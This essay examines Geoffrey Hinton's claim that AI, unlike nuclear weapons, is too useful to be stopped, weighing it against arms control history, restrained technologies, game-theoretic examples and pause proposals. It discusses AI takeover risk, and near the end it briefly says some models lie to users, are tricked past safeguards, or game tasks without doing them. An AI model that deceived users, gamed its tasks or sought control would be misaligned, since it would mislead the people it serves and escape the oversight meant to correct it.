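# Geoffrey Hinton's argument that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is too useful to be stopped

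## What did Hinton say about stopping AI, and when?

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's artificial intelligence, and since 2023 he has been one of the most prominent scientists to warn that AI may escape human control. He has also argued that the world will not stop developing it, because AI promises large gains in medicine, education and productivity, while nuclear weapons are good only for harm. This usefulness argument can support two claims that are easily confused. The feasibility claim is a prediction that nobody can in practice stop AI development. The desirability claim is a judgement that stopping would be a mistake, or at least a hard choice, because the world would lose the benefits. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and which one Hinton made in a given interview often depends on what the interviewer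 had just asked.

### Hinton and the pause letter

Hinton, a British-Canadian cognitive psychologist, spent about fifty years on neural networks, computer models loosely inspired by the brain that learn by changing the strengths of connections between simple units. For much of that time most AI researchers thought they would never work. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built a network that learned to identify objects in photographs. Google bought their company, and he worked there for a decade. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to him and John Hopfield of Princeton for work on artificial neural networks and Boltzmann machines (an early kind of neural network), according to the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024). He left Google in May 2023. A year later, in Digital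 Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he said he had left because he was 75 and due to retire, and because he wanted to speak freely about a danger he had only just begun to take seriously.

Hinton feared that AI would become more intelligent than people and take over. Early in 2023 he had concluded that digital systems learn in a way brains cannot match, because many copies of one model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned. He also reasoned that a system that has a goal and can set its own subgoals would soon find that getting more control helps with almost anything.

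The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had already published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months so that developers could put safety measures in place. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio signed it, but LeCun did not. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that the letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. Hinton had not signed it, and over the next nine days he gave three different reasons why.

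### May 2023

The New York Times broke the news of his departure on 1 May. The first reason, he told the paper, was that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. Hinton expected the contest between Google, Microsoft and others to grow into a global race that only global regulation could stop, and he doubted that such regulation was possible. The reporter, Cade Metz, paraphrased him as saying that it is possible to find out who is working on nuclear weapons, whereas companies and countries can work on AI in secret. The contrast at this stage was about whether the parties to an agreement could check that the others were keeping it, and not, as it was later, about how useful each technology is. In the same interview he said that developers should not "scale this up more until they have understood whether they can control it", which is close to what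 the letter's signatories had asked for.

The next day Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked him whether people needed to "pull the plug". Hinton replied that he did not think "we can stop the progress". His second reason for not signing was that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would not, and that it is very hard to verify who is doing the work. He made this feasibility claim without mentioning medicine or any other benefit.

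Later in the conversation Tapper asked whether companies and governments should meet to agree on rules, and how anyone could guard against rogue nations. This time Hinton drew a parallel with nuclear weapons. He expected little agreement on things like war robots but was more hopeful about agreement on preventing an AI takeover. "If there is a nuclear war, we all lose", he said, and the same holds if the machines take control, so China and the United States ought to be able to reach an agreement. The transcript shows Hinton comparing the position of the rivals, none of whom would gain from the outcome. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* presented the remark more broadly, as ranking AI's danger alongside that of nuclear weapons.

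The likeness and the contrast are broadly compatible, since the likeness is about whether rivals have a motive to agree and the contrast is about whether they could trust an agreement once they had it. Both are separate from the argument that AI is too useful to be stopped.

Hinton brought up AI's benefits in other interviews that week, at first as a reason why stopping it would be undesirable rather than impossible. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said he did not want to "stop developing this stuff" because he expected the benefits to far exceed the risks "in the shorter term". He also said that if everyone in the United States stopped, China would get a big lead. His fear of a takeover was about the longer term, and he did not say in that interview that the benefits outweighed that risk.

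On 3 May, however, at the EmTech Digital conference, Hinton said that it might be rational to stop but naive to expect it, in Brown's paraphrase. His main reason was competition between companies and between countries. In a capitalist system, he argued, nobody can stop Google from competing with Microsoft. He then briefly added that benefits in fields like medicine also make AI hard to stop, which was the first appearance of his argument from usefulness.

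Hinton volunteered the strongest version of the desirability claim two days later, on the American public television programme *PBS NewsHour*. In the exchange as Bennett and Cuevas published it, he was asked what applications he had had in mind decades earlier. He answered that there were a huge number of very good ones, "and that's why it will be a big mistake to stop developing this stuff". His first example was a family doctor who has seen a few hundred million patients instead of a few thousand, including many with the same rare disease as the current patient. He also mentioned better materials for solar panels and predicting floods and earthquakes.

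Only on 9 May did he put the pieces together as an argument about feasibility. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an interview for the programme *Amanpour and Company*, Hari Sreenivasan asked him directly why he had not signed the letter. Hinton called the request "completely unrealistic". He ran through much the same list of uses, with medical scans at the top and climate science at the end, and concluded: "There is no way that's going to be stopped." The letter might have been a sensible way to get media attention, he allowed, but a pause was not a sensible thing to ask for. (He wanted people to ask for money and talent for safety research instead, about as much as goes into making AI more capable.)

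This third reason for not signing, from the PBS interview, is compatible with the other two but differs in kind because it rests on demand for AI. The CNN answer rests on rivalry and secrecy, which a good enough treaty with good enough inspections would address. The PBS answer seems to assume, though Hinton did not say so, that enough of those with the power to build AI stand to gain from it, and that they will not give up those gains to avoid a risk they share with everyone else. AI's usefulness alone does not show that. In the same interview, he also said that countries *would* work together to prevent a takeover, as the Cold War powers had worked together to avoid a global nuclear war. He evidently thought that cooperation on keeping control of AI was realistic but cooperation on a halt was not.

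### From *The New Yorker* to the Nobel Prize

Hinton was less firm in some of his other remarks in 2023. In an October interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he said he had no regrets about his work, in part because of AI's potential for good, and CBS News quoted him on the "huge benefits" in health care. But BOOM's *‘Godfather of AI’, Geoffrey Hinton Warns Of AI Escaping Human Control* reports that he also described the moment as a turning point at which humanity might have to decide whether to develop these systems further. That remark suggests that someone could still make such a decision.

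Hinton gave his fullest answer on the subject that year to Joshua Rothman, ideas editor of *The New Yorker*, on the magazine's radio programme. The episode first aired on 21 November 2023, according to Global Player's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). Rothman said that an ordinary person who does not much want what AI companies are offering, and who hears that nobody knows how to control it, might ask, "Why don't we just unplug it?"

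In the transcript of WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says "It's not unreasonable to say we'd be better off without this." The risk may not be worth it, he says, just as people might have been better off without fossil fuels, though far more primitive. But he predicts that AI won't be stopped, and the first reason he gives is that nations compete, so no one nation could stop it. He says very powerful world governance could possibly stop AI, "if the UN really worked", but adds, "Although even then, it's just so useful." He mentions medicine, says that people just aren't going to stop it, and adds that autonomous weapons also give a nation an advantage. He ends by saying it is "far too late", the words that became the episode's title.

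The order matters because the summary that The New Yorker published with the episode joins "it's not going to happen" to "It's just so useful" with an ellipsis, omitting Hinton's remarks about competition between nations and a world government. In the full answer, usefulness is a second reason, one that would keep AI going even without rivalry between states. This is a stronger claim than the shortened version suggests, and Hinton made it with more hesitation, saying that a working world government could "possibly" succeed in stopping AI.

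Discussing the interview with the programme's host, Rothman said that many people in the field contradict themselves by saying that nobody can stop the technology and then signing a letter proposing to stop it for six months. He called Hinton's view "at least consistent". That seems fair about whether AI can be stopped, but Hinton's statements about whether it should be stopped changed from "a big mistake to stop" in May to "not unreasonable to say we'd be better off without this" in November. These are hard to reconcile unless the first is about the near term and the second is about whether developing AI is worth the risk overall.

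The fossil fuel comparison is also awkward for him. Later in the conversation he tells Rothman that climate change at least has a known remedy, since people can stop burning carbon or find a way to take it out of the air, and that the rest is political will. Fortune (2023) reported that he had told Reuters much the same in May. Fossil fuels are about as useful as any technology people have had, yet he did not conclude that nobody will ever stop burning them.

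In 2024 Hinton continued to emphasize AI's benefits and added education, which had been absent from his lists of May 2023. In an interview that Digital Watch recorded on 31 May, he predicted that everyone would have a private tutor. The closest he came that year to his later comparison with nuclear weapons was a comparison with biology. On the night of the Nobel announcement in October, Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize website asked him about the conferences at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met to agree on limits to their own genetic experiments. Hinton admired what they had done and called it a good model. Unfortunately, he said in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), AI has "many more practical applications" than things like cloning, and so "it's going to be a lot harder". This is a milder form of the usefulness argument, in which AI's many uses make restraint harder but not hopeless.

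Hinton does not yet draw this contrast between AI and nuclear weapons in the CNN, PBS and *New Yorker* transcripts, or in the University of Toronto's extracts from his press conference of 8 October 2024, where he spoke of productivity, health care and the urgent need for safety research. He comes closest to mentioning the bomb in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), from that December, when he says leading researchers hardly disagree that AI more intelligent than people will arrive, "unless of course we blow ourselves up". He may well have used the contrast in a lecture or broadcast of those years. The 2023 and 2024 sources clearly contain the parts of the argument, but the familiar sentence dates from 2025.

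### The contrast with nuclear weapons in 2025

Hinton made the argument on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*, in an episode of 16 June 2025. Bartlett observed that many people must have thought their days were numbered when the atomic bomb came along, that "we're still here", and asked how AI was different. In The Singju Post's transcript, *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton answers that the bomb was "really only good for one thing", and that anyone could see how it worked and that it was very dangerous. He says that AI is good for many things, that it will be magnificent in health care and education, and that almost any industry that has data will use it. Although Bartlett had not asked about stopping AI, Hinton says, "We're not going to stop it because it's too good for too many things."

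Here Hinton combines the claim that AI can't feasibly be stopped with the contrast to nuclear weapons. He also gives a military reason, saying that nobody will stop AI "because it's good for battle robots" and that no country that sells weapons will want to. As evidence he points to the European Union's AI rules, which exempt military uses. Battle robots are an odd example in an argument that AI differs from the bomb by doing good, because all they share with better health care is that somebody wants them, and governments wanted the bomb too.

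The best-known wording of Hinton's argument comes from Bloomberg Television's *Wall Street Week* on 31 October 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) reports that he was asked whether he would go back in time and stop AI from developing. *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (NDTV, 2025) gives the question as whether he would stop AI development altogether if he could. The reports agree on his reply. He said he did not know, then added, "It's not like nuclear weapons, which are only good for bad things." He called the decision difficult because AI can do "tremendous good" in health care and education and should raise productivity in many industries.

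In both wordings, Hinton is asked whether he would stop AI if he could. That is a question about whether stopping AI would be good, and he doesn't take a side. The Bloomberg sentence therefore doesn't show that he thinks AI is unstoppable. In the *New Yorker*, by contrast, he partly concedes that the world would be better off without AI, but predicts that it will get AI anyway.

Hinton also uses the contrast with nuclear weapons for different purposes in the two 2025 interviews. With Bartlett, he uses it to explain why people do not give up AI, which serves them in so many ways. On Bloomberg, he uses it to explain his hesitation about pressing a button that would abolish AI. He thinks the world would lose a great deal without AI, whereas it would lose nothing of value without nuclear weapons.

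It is harder to say how much harm stopping AI would prevent. Hinton's Bloomberg answer helps little, because the harm he went on to discuss was unemployment, which he blamed on "how we organise society" and not on AI. In June he had told Bartlett there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes people out, a figure he described as a gut feeling. Someone who takes that figure seriously can agree with everything he said about health care and education and still press the button to stop AI.

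## Is usefulness what separates AI from nuclear weapons?

In August 2024 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AI would be immensely helpful in health care, "which is why its development cannot be stopped", as quoted by Buntz (2024), in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*. With the nuclear contrast that he added in 2025, the usefulness argument runs like this:

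1. Nuclear weapons bring no benefit.
2. AI brings large benefits.
3. States and firms do not give up large benefits.
4. So nobody will stop AI.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 answers the objection that governments have agreed to limit nuclear weapons and so might agree to limit AI. If nuclear weapons are useless, governments gave up nothing by limiting them, and those limits are weak evidence that they would limit AI. But if states find nuclear weapons useful, every limit they have accepted counts against premise 3.

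### What states get from nuclear weapons

Many people would agree with Hinton's moral judgement that nuclear weapons are only good for bad things, but premise 3 is about what governments and companies want. Governments do want nuclear weapons, chiefly to deter attack. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warned in its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that some world leaders now advocate them as "a guarantee against attack by a hostile state".

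The first attempt to put the bomb under international control failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would risk being the weaker side, even though the weapon had no good uses in Hinton's sense. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over the punishment of violators. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

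Later agreements did better. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members promised not to acquire any. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea now have them too, which makes nine nuclear-armed states. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, estimates in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built bombs and then dismantled them.

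The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. SIPRI estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that these stockpiles held roughly 130 more warheads than a year earlier. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

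So governments limited nuclear weapons but did not stop them, and this record fits the usefulness argument badly. A weapon that is only good for harm has survived for eighty years because some governments find it useful, while many others gave it up even though it could have been useful to them too. Hinton's defenders could fairly reply that several of those governments, such as Germany's and Japan's, had a substitute in the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. But then whether a technology can be stopped depends on the availability of substitutes as well as the size of the benefit.

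Hinton's comparison is also uneven, because it sets one use of nuclear technology against all the uses of AI. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too. Reactors generate electricity, and radioactive isotopes help doctors diagnose and treat cancer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on them to share it, with inspections to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Governments therefore restricted the dangerous part of a useful technology and offered access to the rest as an inducement. The matching proposal for AI would restrict the most dangerous systems and leave medical ones alone, although the line may be harder to draw and experts disagree about whether inspectors could check compliance.

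Unlike a nuclear weapons programme, AI development can make money before it reaches its goal, and this difference does support Hinton's argument. Maas observes in his Verfassungsblog essay that states have found it easier to abandon a technology when it would take a long time to develop, the payoff was uncertain and none of the intermediate steps were profitable. AI companies can sell each model they make on the way to superintelligence, which helps pay for the next one.

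### How large are AI's benefits so far?

Health care is Hinton's favourite example. By May 2025 he had expanded his description of a family doctor from two years earlier to include knowing a patient's genome and remembering every test result, according to RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025). He thought it "a bit optimistic" to expect AI to cure all diseases in ten years, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had predicted, but said he would believe 25. He also expects care to become much cheaper. He said in June 2025 that if doctors were five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*).

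Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that he is right about medicine. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and also helped to detect cancers. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

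There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%, and it met that standard. But the interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers, against 73.8% without it. That difference was statistically significant, and the rate of false alarms was the same. In earlier results from the trial, summarised by The ASCO Post, AI cut radiologists' workload by 44% and screening with it detected 29% more cancers.

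This is a substantial benefit, even though none of these figures is a count of lives saved, but it is weaker support for the claim that nobody can stop AI. The system reads mammograms, and its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 of them. Pausing the training of more powerful general systems would not switch it off. Hinton's all-knowing family doctor and his private tutor for every child probably do need general systems, so his argument depends more on those examples than on scans. For education, RNZ cites a World Economic Forum report that expects the AI market to grow from about US$5 billion to US$112.3 billion in a decade, but this spending forecast doesn't show how much students would learn.

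Hinton's best-known wrong forecast was also about medical scans. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten. In the decade since, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% and there is a severe shortage, according to an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hinton conceded in an email to Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly. He wrote that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

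Hinton has a point about the direction. About three quarters of the more than 1,000 AI applications that American regulators have approved for medicine are in radiology, Lohr reports. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because they also advise other doctors and talk to patients, and partly because cheaper and faster imaging increased the demand for scans, as Hinton's remark about five times as much health care would suggest. They also kept them because Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. A payment rule has therefore limited what AI does in the field that Hinton offers as proof that it is unstoppable.

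The economy-wide benefits are harder to find. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, but that figure reflects every cause of growth, not just AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity had risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022 and that industries using more AI tended to improve faster. But a small set of industries accounted for most of the gains, and AI adoption explained little of the overall change. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than those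 they perceived.

Premise 2 is therefore well supported for some medical uses but still largely a forecast for the economy as a whole. The weaker economic evidence matters less to the feasibility claim than it may seem, because companies act on the profits they expect. In late 2025 Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their combined capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in a year, NDTV reported. Hinton said in the same interview that such investments could not pay off without replacing human labour. If he is right, the money that keeps AI going is largely separate from the good AI does in hospitals and schools, and premise 3 depends on the money.

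### Useful technologies that people have restrained

Premise 3 has many exceptions if it is read as a general rule. Katja Grace, lead researcher at the research group AI Impacts, lists about a dozen in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). One is relevant to Hinton's medical case. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace guesses that economic forces are weaker than people think. Her list shows that valuable technologies are often held back, but the cases differ in how closely they resemble AI.

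The nearest precedent for a pause is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists replaced it with safety guidelines but still ruled out the most dangerous work. As with AI, leaders of the field raised the alarm, and the technology turned out to be very useful (it now produces most of the world's insulin). But recombinant DNA research, unlike AI, involved a fairly small community of scientists, most of them publicly funded, with hardly any products on sale, so a delay of months did them little harm.

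Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already a large business when governments agreed to cut their production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, but the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects everyone from ultraviolet light. This resembles AI in that companies made the profits while the whole world shared the harm. But a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes, so people kept their refrigerators. Specialised medical AI may replace some of what superintelligence would offer, but nobody has a safe substitute for all of it.

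Countries have held back from human germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit, without any global treaty. Grace points out that they have done so even though editing might make them more competitive, and that China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. This counts against the view that rivalry between countries always defeats restraint. But a country would have to wait a generation for the advantage, and parents who want to avoid a serious inherited disease can often have embryos screened instead. AI brings benefits sooner, and far more people already use it.

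Nuclear power is perhaps the strongest of these cases against premise 3, because governments gave up large and obvious benefits. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Jeffrey Heninger studied this and two other cases for AI Impacts, whose *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them. Restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and led to thousands of deaths a year. Accidents turned the public against it, and regulators had more to fear from approving something dangerous than from blocking something good. But these countries had other sources of electricity, and neighboring France kept building reactors. Italy's decision protected Italians from accidents at Italian plants, whereas a single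 powerful AI system built elsewhere might endanger everyone, so restraint in some countries might not be enough.

Heninger's other cases involve even larger sums. Cooling the planet by geoengineering, such as by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process.

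AI Impacts gives the main reason for doubting that these cases apply to AI. Much of the technologies' value would have gone to the public, and it is unclear how much any company or government could have captured. The group expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. I think premise 3 is defensible only if narrowed to say that states and firms seldom give up a large benefit when they can keep it for themselves, have no good substitute and expect rivals to take it. AI meets those conditions better than any of the cases above, which is a good reason to expect restraint to be difficult, but not to rule it out.

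### An illustration with five developers

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two ways usefulness can make AI hard to stop. Suppose five developers are deciding whether to keep building more powerful AI. Each developer that continues gains 10 but adds a 0.5% chance of a disaster in which everyone would lose 1,000. One developer's decision to continue therefore gives everyone, including that developer, an expected loss of 5 (0.5% of 1,000).

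| Expected result for each developer | Gain of 10 | Gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| It continues and the other four stop | 10 − 5 = 5 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| It stops and the other four continue | −20 | −20 |
| All five continue | 10 − 25 = −15 | 30 − 25 = 5 |
| All five stop | 0 | 0 |

With a gain of 10, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the others do, because its gain exceeds the 5 it loses from its own added risk. All five continue and end up at −15, though they would have ended up at 0 if all had stopped. No developer has a reason to stop alone, but all would benefit from an agreement to stop. With a gain of 30, they all end up at 5 by continuing, so even stopping together is no longer desirable for them. The two thresholds are 5, where a developer's gain covers the risk it adds for itself, and 25, where the gain covers the risk from all five. To show that an agreement is not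 worth having, Hinton would need to show that the gain is above 25, not only that AI is very useful.

The result also depends on how dangerous the developers believe AI to be. The total risk in the example is only 2.5%. At 10%, the low end of Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe people out, each developer would add an expected loss of 20. Developers with a gain of 30 would still continue, and each would end up at −70. At 20%, each would add an expected loss of 40, so a developer that believed the figure would stop without any agreement.

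Rivalry can change the incentives. One of Grace's models has two players. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1, and if either or both build, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that lowers both players' payoffs by 10. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. A player whose rival builds can expect −6 from building and −10 from holding back, so it builds. If the rival holds back, building yields −1 and holding back yields 0, so it holds back too. Because each player wants to do whatever the other does, an agreement would be easier to keep than in the five-developer example, where developers are always tempted to cheat. If the danger were much lower, however, each player would want to build whatever the other did, as in an ordinary arms race.

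Someone who develops no AI also bears the expected loss of 25 when all five developers continue, and comes out ahead only if enough of the benefits reach them. With a gain of 30, the developers could be right to prefer continuing while everyone else would be right to want them stopped. In the interview quoted by Ma, Hinton predicts that AI "will make a few people much richer and most people poorer".

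## Does it follow that the answer is safety research and not a pause?

Hinton argued that since nobody will stop AI, people should keep developing it and spend far more on making it safe. He told Reuters on 5 May 2023 that a pause was "utterly unrealistic" but that the danger was close enough to justify working very hard on it at once (The Star, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). He tweeted the same day that AI had so much possible benefit that development should continue, with "comparable resources" going into safety (Daniel, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, 2023).

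He gave a fuller version on 9 February 2024 at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* quotes him as saying that slowing AI down "is not feasible" and "is not the main point". The main point, he said, was that people can figure out how to make AI benevolent and should put huge effort into doing so. He thought there was too much economic gain from going fast for AI to be slowed down, and cited OpenAI as a case where everything had been "slanted entirely in favor of safety, and profits still won".

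In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The crisis shows that directors with a safety mission and legal control of a company could not prevail against its staff and investors. But the board did not give safety as its reason and had not proposed to slow anything down. It was also acting alone, so the staff could threaten to leave for Microsoft. A law that bound Microsoft as well as OpenAI would have made that threat much weaker.

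In the same talk, Hinton said he wanted governments to stop companies from releasing the weights of large models, the learned connection strengths that let anyone run a model and retrain it. He said releasing them was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). Yet open weights are useful. A hospital can run such a model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study its internal workings. Hinton was therefore asking governments to restrict a useful technology, and comparing it to nuclear weapons to make his case. His defenders can say that this ban is easier than a pause because many companies prefer to keep their weights secret anyway, but that would mean usefulness alone does not decide what governments can restrict.

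Giving safety "comparable resources" would also restrain laboratories considerably. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports an interview in which Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that most laboratories put about 80% of their effort into capability. If the other 20% went to safety, a laboratory that moved to an even split on the same budget would cut its capability work by three eighths. To avoid the cut, it would have to raise its total budget by 60%. Either way it would lose ground to a rival that did neither, and Hinton thinks this same pressure rules out a pause. Some safety work also makes products more reliable, which probably weakens the pressure here but doesn't remove it.

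Hinton's case for more safety research is strong whether or not a pause is possible, but his case against asking for a pause needs more support. Critics have disputed it on several grounds.

### The charge of fatalism

If enough people believe that nobody will stop AI, their belief may help make it true. David Remnick, who hosts *The New Yorker*'s radio programme, raised something like this worry in 2023 with Joshua Rothman, who had interviewed Hinton. Rothman had described a common argument, which Hinton had not made to him, that the best way to control AI is to keep working on it. "That sounds a little fatalistic", Remnick said, according to the WNYC Studios transcript. Rothman answered that Hinton would probably say "stoic", and that Hinton sees his own position as realist.

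How much a forecast matters depends on the kind of race. In Katja Grace's two-player model, each player wants to build if the other builds and to hold back if the other holds back. With her numbers, a player should build if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to build.[^1] A famous scientist who announces that everybody will carry on could raise a worried government's estimate above that low threshold. In the earlier example with five developers and a gain of 10, the forecast wouldn't change any developer's decision, because each does better by continuing, no matter what it expects the others to do.

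[^1]: If the rival builds with probability q, building yields −6q − (1 − q) = −1 − 5q and holding back yields −10q. Building is better when q is above 0.2.

Hinton's best defence is that the American and Chinese governments do not get their beliefs about each other from him. Thousands of people signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, but no leading laboratory announced one. A scientist who distorts a forecast to keep people's hopes up will also be less believable when he warns them about something else.

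This is a better reason to think a pause unlikely than to rule one out. Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he saw no "chance whatsoever of getting a pause", because China would not join one. In the same week he told CNN that China and the United States ought to be able to agree on preventing an AI takeover. If they can, it is hard to see why the chance of a pause should be zero, since the two governments might decide that preventing a takeover requires one.

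### Stopping superintelligence and keeping the tools

Much of what Hinton likes about AI does not require superintelligence. The system in the Swedish breast-screening trial only reads mammograms. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is just as narrow. So governments could perhaps stop the dangerous kind of AI and keep most of the benefits.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). He thinks the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and that developers should build tools that lack at least one of these properties. He would set the boundary by limiting computation. The countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which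 could lower the limits as algorithms improve. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals of this kind and reports that Aguirre would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require a licence above 10²⁵.

A halt to general AI would also slow some specialised AI, even if the law did not restrict it, because the two share chips, methods and funding. AlphaFold, for example, borrowed a central technique from language models. The companies that pay for much of the research earn their money from general models, since one model can serve lawyers, programmers and students, whereas a specialised tool needs its own data and customers.

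How much it would slow depends on where governments set the limit. The strictest of the eight proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about four times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows. Aguirre's limit would allow a developer to use about 250 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 took.

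Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and would make exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. But they would ban research into better general methods, and they admit that the ban would have to be "somewhat broad within AI" and that the agreement gives up some beneficial capabilities. The usefulness argument therefore does count against a selective halt, but much less would be lost than Hinton's list of what AI can do for medicine and education suggests, because the list includes benefits that people would keep. For example, people could still use today's general models, which can already tutor a child to some extent.

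### Whether safety research can finish in time

Hinton's advice works only if safety researchers solve the problem before somebody builds superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, think they won't. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the protest movement PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, makes the less extreme claim that safety research is falling behind capabilities. PauseAI wants a halt to training more powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe.

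Scher and colleagues set out some of the reasoning. An AI system's behaviour comes from a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of weights or more, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights what the system will do in a new situation, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Developers have also failed at easier control problems. Users can still trick leading models into producing output their developers tried to prevent, and some models lie to their users or find ways to score well on a task without doing it. Harder problems may show up only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

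If that is right, money alone will not fix it. Twice as many researchers can run twice as many experiments, but they may not understand the results twice as fast, and they do not get a second try at the last step. Hinton told Rothman in November 2023 that, even with good governance, "we don't even know how to solve the technical problem". Three months later he said that people can figure it out, but he offered no new method that would explain the difference.

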